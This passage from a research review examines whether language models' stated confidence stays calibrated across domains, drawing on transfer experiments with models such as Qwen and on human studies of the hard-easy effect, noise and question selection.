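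In one of these, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the prompt. They chose a cutoff for Qwen3-4B meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers it gave. With the original prompt, 7.3% of those answers were wrong. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% were wrong at the same cutoff. A new cutoff chosen for the new prompt reduced errors to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

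In another test, they chose a cutoff using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the test questions resembled those used to choose the cutoff. The average error rate was still 9.9%, so many of the violations must have been small. Using a separate cutoff for each level of difficulty eliminated the violations.

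The paper also reports that cutoffs chosen on one set of factual questions, Natural Questions, completely failed to transfer to another, TriviaQA. This is weak evidence about transfer, because cutoffs chosen on up to 500 TriviaQA questions didn't work on TriviaQA either. The confidence scores were apparently of little use on that dataset.

Graded answers from the new domain helped a lot. When Llama 3.1 8B moved to ARC, a cutoff based on 50 graded ARC questions let it answer 28% of the rest, and one based on 500 let it answer 70%, about as many as a cutoff set on ARC normally allows. With only 25, it couldn't answer any, because even a perfect score on 25 questions doesn't rule out an error rate above 10%. This fits the human experiments, which suggested that a learner usually needs some graded answers in a new domain.

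Probes have a similar weakness. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems to predict whether small Qwen models would answer correctly. They trained a separate "assessor" model, which saw only the question, to do the same. Both methods could improve calibration on mathematics, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to coding or factual questions. Li and colleagues think such predictors tend to learn superficial patterns, such as how hard a problem looks, instead of the model's own uncertainty.

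Their own method did better with the same training problems. It trains the model itself to state a confidence before answering, and rewards it when that confidence matches its actual success rate. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. So a failed probe doesn't show that calibration can't transfer, because the problem may be the probe itself.

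### Consistency as a signal in new domains

If confidence falls back on consistency in unfamiliar domains, its reliability there depends on how well consistency indicates correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* suggests that it often does so quite well. The researchers compared several measures of confidence on models that reason before answering, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. When they measured consistency by sampling 100 further answers to each question, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.035 on mathematics and 0.141 on factual and science questions, compared with 0.135 and 0.398 for the models' stated confidence.

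Consistency measured in this way doesn't depend on earlier training data, so moving to a new domain can't make it out of date. But sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the paper also has a method that learns to predict consistency from a single answer. This method lost some accuracy when it moved between datasets. Its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095 on mathematics and from 0.119 to 0.157 on the other questions, which was still much better than stated confidence.

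Consistency was a worse guide on the factual and science questions than on mathematics, which would make sense if models repeat factual mistakes across attempts more often. Whether the model reasons first also seems to matter. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer the GSM8K problems with just a number, its consistency had an ECE of 0.27. Reasoning step by step may help by giving a model more chances to make different mistakes on different attempts, so that its wrong answers agree less often. The paper acknowledges that its method will fail where a model is consistently wrong.

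Nearly all of these experiments used models far weaker than the leading ones. Yax and colleagues point out that the more competent a model is, the better its consistency predicts whether it is right, so the problem should shrink as models improve. It may not disappear, because a strong model's remaining mistakes could be mostly those its sources share. *BAS* (2026), a paper on using stated confidence to make decisions, found that frontier models had near-zero ECE on medical exam questions but were severely overconfident in harder settings. Uneven calibration isn't confined to small models, though difficulty could equally explain this result.

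Some evidence suggests that a model's calibration depends on more than its accuracy. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models weakened in different ways, such as by damaging part of their memory or cutting their reasoning short. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in how overconfident they were, depending on how they had reached that accuracy.

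More importantly, none of these studies varied the feedback itself. They moved models between subjects, prompts and types of task, nearly all of which had an answer key. Their results suggest that calibration depends on having graded answers to similar questions. Such answers are scarcest where outcomes are late or disputed, so calibration may be worse there, but that is an inference. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same medical questions, grading every answer from one copy and only the most confident answers from the other. Physicians get similarly selective feedback when they find out whether they were right only for the patients they X-ray. Because both copies would face the same questions, any difference in calibration would come from the feedback.

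## The view that calibration is a general skill

On this view, a model learns to detect signs that an answer may be wrong, such as a reasoning step that doesn't follow or two attempts that give different answers. Many of these signs are the same in every subject, so a model that has learned to lower its confidence when they appear in mathematics should do the same in history or law. If the view is right, the model should state high confidence in new subjects where it does well and low confidence where it does badly, rather than becoming more cautious everywhere, even if no one has graded its answers there.

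### Early evidence of self-knowledge

The view got early support from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), which studied two kinds of self-assessment. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. This worked encouragingly well on a wide range of tasks, and better when the model could first look at several of its own attempts. In the second, models were trained to predict from the question alone the probability that they could answer it, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know".

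Kadavath and colleagues found that models easily learned to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, on questions like those they had trained on. This ability transferred to some extent, for example from trivia to story completion and mathematics. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint for solving a mathematics problem, so the models were responding to the information they had as well as to the topic.

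But the transfer was only partial, and P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that a model might be learning how hard questions are in general, rather than whether it can answer them itself. A sense of general difficulty could still transfer to new subjects, but it wouldn't be self-knowledge.

### From news forecasts to exam questions

More recent experiments have found better transfer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied forecasting, where outcomes normally come late. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 forecasting questions with short answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. The events had already happened, so a grading model could mark each forecast immediately. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give an answer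 and a probability, and rewarded it for both accuracy and a good Brier score.

The training also improved calibration on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro. The third prediction was about transfer in the opposite direction, from checkable tasks to questions with late or disputed outcomes. Still, the result suggests that the two kinds of question have enough in common for confidence training on one to help with the other.

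Some of the improvement may just come from the model stating lower confidence. Before training, the model got about 19% of a set of validation forecasts right, so a reward for accurate confidence would have taught it to state low probabilities often. That habit alone would help on SimpleQA, where small models get few answers right. Better calibration on GPQA and MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence of a general skill, but lower confidence would help there too if the model started out overconfident.

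Changing the question format within forecasting was a bigger obstacle to transfer. Chandak and colleagues compared training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions with training on 20,000 open-ended ones. They scored open-ended forecasts with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and always stating 0% confidence earns 0. Training on open-ended questions raised this score from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Kelly and Mandel found a similar split between question formats among intelligence analysts.

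### From mathematics to general knowledge

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether transfer is more than caution, because it trained models only on mathematics and then tested them on question sets of very different difficulty. It used two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and 30,000 problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this estimate with the answer's grade.

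The table shows the second estimate before and after confidence training, along with accuracy after training.

| Test set | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
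| GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

The 7B model must have lowered its confidence on the datasets where it did worse, because a fixed level of confidence would have produced much larger calibration errors than it actually had. Its average confidence on mathematics was about 78%. If it had stated 78% on everything, its ECE would have been 0.15 on TriviaQA, 0.40 on GPQA and 0.73 on SimpleQA.

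In one of the methods that Finlay and colleagues used for comparison, the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning. Its calibration errors were almost exactly those of a model that says "80%" every time. It got 83% of the mathematics problems right (ECE 0.023), 62% of TriviaQA (0.18), 61% of GPQA (0.19) and 5% of SimpleQA (0.76). Its ECE on mathematics was about as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC there was 0.508, close to chance.

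CALIBER's results on SimpleQA are less impressive. The 7B model's accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence there was between about 25% and 35%. That is more than 40 points lower than on mathematics, even though the model had no graded factual questions to learn from. But its accuracy was 73 points lower, so it was still very overconfident. The larger model did worse, with an average confidence between about 35% and 45%.

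The way the training used the grades also affected transfer. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the training compared the first estimate with a single grade and the second with the success rate over several attempts. The 7B model then did slightly better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024, but worse on all three new sets. On SimpleQA, its ECE rose from 0.296 to 0.529. A test on mathematics alone would therefore have favoured the version that transferred worse. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the original first estimate teaches the model to recognise a question's type and difficulty, though they haven't tested this directly.

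These results are also hard to reconcile with the sharp boundary that *Confidence is Not Universal* found between reasoning and looking up information. Training on mathematics improved both calibration and discrimination on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall. Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning, as Damani and colleagues did, which may be why they didn't find the same boundary.

### Between mathematics, code and facts

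In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between mathematics and code in both directions. Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence, and uses their relative probability instead of asking the model to write a number. Training Qwen3-8B only on code reduced its ECE on mathematics from 0.472 to 0.117, nearly as low as the 0.103 it reached after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics reduced its ECE on code from 0.418 to 0.138, compared with 0.064 after training on code.

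The code-trained model also adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the problems. On seven sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy ranged from 27% to 89%, while its ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. If it had expressed the same confidence on every set, it would have been off by at least 31 percentage points on one of them. These figures are averages of three training runs, which differed a lot on some sets.

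Code is fairly close to mathematics, since both require reasoning and a program can check the answers. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a bigger gap, from mathematics to factual questions. While Qwen3-8B was learning mathematics, they recorded its internal activity for each answer and whether the answer was right. They then trained a small separate network, CoCal, to predict correctness from that activity.

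One version of CoCal had an ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on factual questions, although the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%. Its average confidence fell from 59% on mathematics to 35% on SQuAD, one of the factual sets, which was close to its 32% accuracy there. But on another set, WebQuestions, it was underconfident by 13 points.

Other methods transferred much worse in the same experiment. Damani and colleagues' Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.105 on mathematics but 0.354 on the factual questions. A network with the same design as CoCal, trained only on answers from the finished model, had an ECE of 0.176. CoCal learned from answers the model gave throughout its training, including early stages when it made more mistakes. Ni and colleagues think this wider range of answers explains the better transfer. If they are right, a model needs many examples of its own failures to learn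 calibration as a general skill, and the usual practice of training on a finished model's answers provides fewer.

CoCal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones seems to have transferred less well than its calibration, but this doesn't show that a learned skill failed to transfer. The AUROC of its best version on this measure fell from 0.896 on mathematics to 0.726 on factual questions. The AUROC of answer consistency, which involves no confidence training, fell by about the same amount, from 0.904 to 0.739, so factual mistakes were apparently harder to detect by either method. To find out whether a learned skill failed to transfer, researchers also need to train a model in the new domain and see how much better it does.

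### Three domains of biology

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, made this comparison with hypotheses from published biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some of them irrelevant, and gives the probability that a further experiment supported the hypothesis. The questions come from three domains:

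- **Drug effects:** how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells.
- **Gene dependency:** which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, tested by disabling the genes.
- **Genetic associations:** which genetic variants are linked to which human traits.

Each domain has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, and the researchers chose them so that half of the hypotheses were true. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters on all three domains, using log loss. They then trained three more copies on two domains each and tested every copy on the domain it had missed. For each missed domain, they calculated how much of the full improvement the copy had kept:

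retention = (untrained score − score after training on the other two domains) / (untrained score − score after training on all three).

For drug effects, the Brier scores give (0.3634 − 0.2535)/(0.3634 − 0.2063), or 70.0%. The last two columns of the table show the same kind of calculation for the calibration and resolution parts of the Brier score.

| Missed domain | Brier, untrained | Brier, trained on other two | Brier, trained on all three | Brier gain kept | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
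|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70.0% | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 45.6% | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26.3% | 58% | −7% |

The models kept most of their improvement in calibration but almost none of their improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. This was not very useful in practice, because in two of the three domains left out of their training, the models did no better than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50% every time.

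Retention was probably lowest for genetic associations because success there depends on specific facts that training on drugs and cancer cells couldn't provide. Without any evidence, the model trained on all three domains gave the correct verdict an average probability of 73%, and the evidence added only five percentage points. Variants that lie close together are often inherited together, so a model trained on one variant can guess about its neighbours.

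Igoe and colleagues also tested two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without extra training. Both ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores of 0.277 and 0.288 were worse than answering 50% every time would give. The models' probabilities were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. This counts against a simple rule that models are overconfident in unfamiliar domains.

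But the underconfidence here was a bias towards "no", which is different from underconfidence in one's own answers. A model that gives a probability of 25% to hypotheses that are true half the time is also 75% sure that they are false. It is right about that only half the time, so it is overconfident that they are false.

The models' bias may partly reflect how often results in each domain are usually positive. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements showed a significant effect and about 10% of the gene and cell combinations were dependencies, while the catalogue of genetic associations contains mostly positive findings. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was about 0.08 on genetic associations, compared with 0.33 on drug effects and 0.31 on gene dependency, as one would expect if it relied on these usual rates. This is probably not the whole explanation, since telling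 models to assume a 50% rate improved calibration only modestly.

### Separating scale from ranking

The biology results suggest a compromise between the general and local views. Training might teach a model both roughly how high its probabilities should be and how to rank cases by likelihood, but only the first would carry over to new domains. This fits the experiments on people, in which training mostly changed how high their probability estimates were.

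The compromise doesn't fit several of the experiments on language models. Fan and colleagues' code-trained model kept about 96% of the improvement in ECE on mathematics by Igoe and colleagues' retention formula, but it also kept about 73% of the improvement in AUROC. This comparison is rough because the code-trained and mathematics-trained models also differed in accuracy. CALIBER's larger model became much better at ranking its trivia answers after training on mathematics. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the opposite happened on questions about common misconceptions, where GPT-4.1 mini's ranking improved while its ECE got worse.

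The results may differ because the models were judging different things. In mathematics, code and trivia, they judged their own answers and could use signs such as a gap in their reasoning. In biology, they judged hypotheses that came from someone else's data. Telling true hypotheses from false ones requires knowledge of genes and drugs, so resolution in that experiment mostly measures skill at biology. Stone and Opel's study of art periods had the same limitation. Knowledge of drug effects unsurprisingly doesn't help with human genetics, and this is weak evidence about whether a sense of one's own mistakes would transfer.

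Separating scale from ranking therefore helps explain the biology results but doesn't settle the dispute. A model's ranking of its own answers can carry over when its mistakes show similar signs in both domains, as they seem to in code and mathematics. Whether the scale carries over depends on whether the model is about as accurate in the new domain or can tell that it isn't.

### Moving to a different base rate

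The biology models didn't face this second problem, because half of the hypotheses in every domain were true. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why calibration transferred. A model could have learned from any two domains that its probabilities should average about 50%, which would have improved its calibration in the third even if it had learned nothing about weighing evidence.

If the researchers had kept the natural rate for drug effects, only 9% of the hypotheses would have been true. A model's probabilities would then have been 41 percentage points too high on average if they still averaged 50%. Assigning 50% to every hypothesis would have given a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for assigning 9% to every hypothesis.

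If the evidence is equally strong in both settings, correcting for a new base rate is simple. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. When the base rate falls from 50% to 9%, multiplying those odds by 9/91 gives about 0.4 to 1, or 28%. The correction requires only the new base rate, which a user could estimate roughly from a hundred graded examples. But a model that has neither examples nor the rate can't make this correction, because it can't infer from a single hypothesis how many of the others are true.

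Nobody has published this test for the biology models. The closest evidence comes from models judging their own answers, where a fall in accuracy is similar to a fall in the base rate. CoCal adjusted well on average when accuracy halved, but CALIBER made only part of the necessary adjustment when accuracy fell to 5%. A model that can't recall an answer has some sign that it is likely to be wrong, but it can't tell when questions were picked because models tend to get them wrong, as SimpleQA's were. The biology models would have even less evidence that they were likely to be wrong, so their calibration would probably transfer much less well to a domain where few hypotheses are true.

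## The view that difficulty explains the differences

The models in CALIBER were most overconfident on SimpleQA, the question set that was hardest for them. On the difficulty view, the difficulty of the questions fully explains this result, because models' confidence drops too little as questions get harder.

Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) traces it to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. People in that study answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. They were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they got more.

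### How noise can produce the effect

Random error can produce the hard-easy effect without any bias. Suppose a person gets the same feedback on 100 easy questions, of which she answers 90% correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which she answers 60% correctly. She can tell which are which and reports the matching percentage as her confidence, but a quarter of the time she writes down the other one by mistake. Her average confidence is then 82.5% on the easy questions and 67.5% on the hard ones, so she is underconfident by 7.5 points on the easy set and overconfident by 7.5 on the hard one.

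*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this kind of noise to reconcile research that found people underconfident with research that found them overconfident. Which pattern appears depends on how researchers group the judgments. If they group the same 200 answers by the confidence the person wrote down, she looks overconfident where she is most sure, because only 82.5% of the answers she marked 90% are right. If they group the answers by difficulty, she looks underconfident on the questions she knows best.

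Feedback on her overall record wouldn't remove the effect. Suppose she learns that she is right 82.5% of the time when she says "90%" and 67.5% of the time when she says "60%", and starts reporting those figures instead. She is now perfectly calibrated over the 200 questions, but her average confidence is about 79% on the easy set and 71% on the hard one. The gap between her average confidence and her accuracy has grown from 7.5 points to about 11 on each set. To close these gaps, she would have to get better at telling easy questions from hard ones, or get separate feedback on each set.

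Juslin and colleagues describe two other ways the effect can arise. With two choices, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so errors can only lower an answer that should be 100% and raise one that should be 50%. A person who picked numbers at random from this scale would average 75% on every set, which is about where overconfidence changed to underconfidence in the 1977 study.

Luck can also make overconfidence appear to depend on difficulty. Suppose a person answers two equally hard sets of questions with 75% confidence and happens to get 80% right on one and 70% on the other. The first set looks easier, and she looks underconfident on it, because the same lucky guesses affect both measurements. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each set in half, then measuring difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other.

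In data from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, people were about 6 points more overconfident on question sets where they got 10 points fewer right. Correcting for the ends of the scale and for luck reduced this difference to 2 points, which wasn't statistically different from zero. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because errors in the two corrections could add up.

Harvey (1997) objects that people who attribute overconfidence to noise seem to be using the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The cause makes little immediate difference to someone relying on a model's answers, though. If the model's confidence falls only half as far as its accuracy on hard questions, they will trust too many wrong answers whether the cause is noise or bias.

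### How researchers choose the questions

Quiz writers like surprising facts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, warned that a study with few questions may happen to include many deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Perfect calibration is impossible on such questions, because reasoning that usually works leads people to the wrong answer.

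Juslin and colleagues tested how much the choice of questions matters by collecting results from 130 groups of participants. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, the questions were hand-picked or the researchers hadn't said how they chose them. Average confidence was 73% for both sets of questions, but people got 72% of the random questions right and only 64% of the others. They were therefore overconfident by 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the others.

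The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had objected to earlier results like this, arguing that the random questions were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared only sets that were equally hard. Where people got 65% right on average, they were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty can't account for the whole difference. But half the overconfidence remained with random questions, and Sieck (2007) notes that Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence when they controlled how questions were chosen.

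Sieck also describes a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people became less overconfident after they learned the answers to a few especially tough questions at the start of a test, presumably because they then expected more tricks. The feedback helped them work out what kind of test they were taking, which they couldn't easily tell from one question at a time.

Language models have a similar problem with selected questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, and 100 from SimpleQA, whose writers looked for questions that models get wrong. Its accuracy was 74% on Natural Questions and 31% on SimpleQA, but its average stated confidence rose from 77% to 87%.

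However, GPT-4o had some ability to recognise that the SimpleQA questions were hard. When Xu and colleagues showed it ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer, without asking for the answers, its average confidence was 75% on Natural Questions and 25% on SimpleQA, where it later got 36% right. The confidence it stated alongside an answer didn't reflect this ability. The difficulty view doesn't explain why the way of asking should matter so much.

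### Changing the difficulty and keeping the subject

Most question sets that differ in difficulty also differ in subject, format and how the questions were chosen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) includes a test that avoids this problem. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. They gave six question sets to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right.

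The averages below, worked out from the paper's results for each model, give every model equal weight.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (judging whether a given answer is true) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT (logic puzzles from a law school test) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
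| SAT (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ (school science) | 96% | 91% | −5 |

The models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest, as the difficulty view predicts. But difficulty doesn't predict how large the calibration errors are. Accuracy on the three hardest sets differed by only about 6 points, while overconfidence ranged from 7 points to 25.

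LifeEval is the test in which only difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability. With a tolerance of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a tolerance of twenty years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points when the actual probability rose by 82.

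This is cleaner evidence than the older human studies provide. Because the researchers calculated the probability of success instead of counting right answers, a lucky run can't make a question look easier and the model look more underconfident at the same time. They also varied age, sex and tolerance systematically, so nobody could have filled the test with trick questions. Except for any part that may be noise near the ends of the scale, the effect must come from how the models form or report their confidence.

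The averages combine five reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o3, with six chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, and the two groups differ greatly. Michael and colleagues measured how many points of overconfidence each extra point of difficulty added. This slope is ideally 0, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
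|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Overconfidence added per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1. Its confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the tolerance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than one point more accurate, but its ECE was 0.025, compared with Haiku's 0.267. The two models answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, so difficulty can't explain the tenfold difference in calibration error.

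Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the answers with no sign of memorised values. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of reasoning models, though these models also tended to be newer and generally more capable.

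Models may respond to difficulty less than people do, but this seems to depend on the model. Moore and Healy (2008) found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Xu and colleagues compared their human data with three models from 2024, using science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did, and Llama 3's and Claude 3's barely changed.

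The slopes from LifeEval suggest that reasoning models may adjust their confidence to difficulty better than people do. Their slope of 0.17 means that their confidence followed about 83% of the change in difficulty, compared with 27% for chat models. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest, the corresponding figures were 37% for untrained people and 60% for researchers who knew the literature. The comparison is rough because lifespan questions include an explicit tolerance, while trivia questions have few signs of how hard they are.

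### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Outside LifeEval, better-calibrated models are usually also more accurate, which makes it hard to tell whether their confidence is better. Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for this:

- **Same outcomes:** compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- **Same mix:** give one model's right and wrong answers different weights, so that its accuracy matches the other's.
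- **Same answers:** have both models judge a shared pool of answers.

The second method can reverse a ranking, as in this small example. Model A gets 90% of its answers right, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 94%, so it is overconfident by 4 points. Model B gets 60% right, with 85% confidence in its right answers and 70% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 79%, so it is overconfident by 19 points. If A's answers are reweighted so that only 60% are right, its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high and makes A look worse than B.

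Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models with reasoning on and off, on five question sets. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of the three methods reversed the ranking by ordinary ECE. Part of the apparent calibration advantage of large models and of reasoning therefore comes from getting more answers right. LifeEval's result for reasoning models doesn't have this problem, since accuracy was already almost equal.

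However, reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident by 30 points if its answers are reweighted to 60% accuracy. The method shows how a model's confidence differs between its right and wrong answers, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. It is therefore better to compare domains using questions that are equally hard for the model than to reweight its answers afterwards.

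### Difficulty that all models share

The difficulty view assumes that confidence follows difficulty at least loosely. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence follows what is difficult for that particular model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and recorded each response as yes or no. Questions from one of the benchmarks, SQuAD, normally come with a passage containing the answer, but they removed the passages so the models had to rely on what they knew.

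On the factual benchmarks, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. On SQuAD, a single difficulty scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in their answers. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. When one model said yes and another said no, the first was barely more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared between models of similar accuracy.

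Other models' opinions were often more informative than a model's own. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku about each SQuAD question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. This confidence predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average opinion of all the models. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.73 for its own confidence and 0.75 for the average.

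In mathematics, differences in confidence did predict which model would do better, but only when one model in the pair was a reasoning model and the other wasn't. Reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could, which Moran and Whiting don't count as self-knowledge. Their confidence would still help a user who wants to know which answers to trust.

These results support the difficulty view only partly, because the shared scale measures how hard a question looks. Across all SQuAD questions, the scale had a correlation of 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for the models. On questions where the models differed in both confidence and success, the correlation was 0.23. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, since excluding the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation of this kind. Even so, the scale apparently matched actual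 difficulty much better at the extremes than in between.

People seem to share this weakness. Across 16 experiments with two-choice questions, Koriat (2018) found that confidence was positively correlated with accuracy on questions that most people got right, and negatively correlated on questions that most people got wrong. People were confident when nearly everyone agreed, whether the popular answer was right or wrong. Yax and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in a model's trained confidence.

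A model should therefore be most overconfident where questions look easier than they are. The question about potatoes and Ireland misleads people in this way, and a question about a reversed medical guideline could mislead a model. Feedback still matters under this view, because graded answers are one of the few ways to learn that a kind of question is harder than it looks.

### Regularity as a cause of difficulty

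The difficulty and feedback views also overlap because how regular a domain is limits how accurate anyone can be. Someone with perfect knowledge of the life tables would succeed on only 57% of LifeEval questions on average, and most of the models came within four points of that. These questions are hard almost entirely because individual lifespans are irregular.

If irregularity makes questions hard, and hard questions make models overconfident, then regularity affects calibration through difficulty. Comparing a regular and an irregular domain at equal accuracy holds difficulty constant, which would hide some or all of this effect. Researchers who made that comparison might wrongly conclude that regularity doesn't matter.

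A question can also be hard because the model lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and this kind of difficulty seems to affect confidence differently. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42% of the LSAT puzzles right with 81% confidence. On LifeEval, its true chance of success was 54% and its confidence was 53%. The puzzles were 13 points harder, so overconfidence would have risen by 13 points if confidence had stayed the same. It rose by 40 because the model was much more confident on the puzzles. There were only 86 puzzles, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large difference.

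This goes against the simplest form of the fourth prediction, that overconfidence grows as regularity falls. This model was far more overconfident about logic puzzles, which are perfectly regular, than about lifespans, which aren't. One likely reason is that a question with a one-year tolerance is obviously hard, while a faulty deduction can look just like a sound one. Lifespans are also among the best-documented chance events, so the feedback on them is good, and a model can learn the right probabilities from published statistics.

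### What a fair test needs

To separate feedback from difficulty, researchers would need two domains in which the same model is equally accurate and only the feedback differs. Michael and colleagues' data appear to contain one near match, HaluEval at 52% and LifeEval at about 53%, and the models were 10 points more overconfident on HaluEval. But on HaluEval the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false, so the 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true. It would be the same for a model that spotted every false answer.

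A better pair of domains might be predicting whether appeals succeed and predicting whether lawsuits settle before trial. Courts publish the results of many appeals, while many settlements leave little public record, so a model would have read far more appeal outcomes. Researchers could still score the model's predictions in both domains using an insurer's private records. They would have to rate the feedback in each domain before seeing any results, so that they couldn't label a domain as having poor feedback because the model did badly there.

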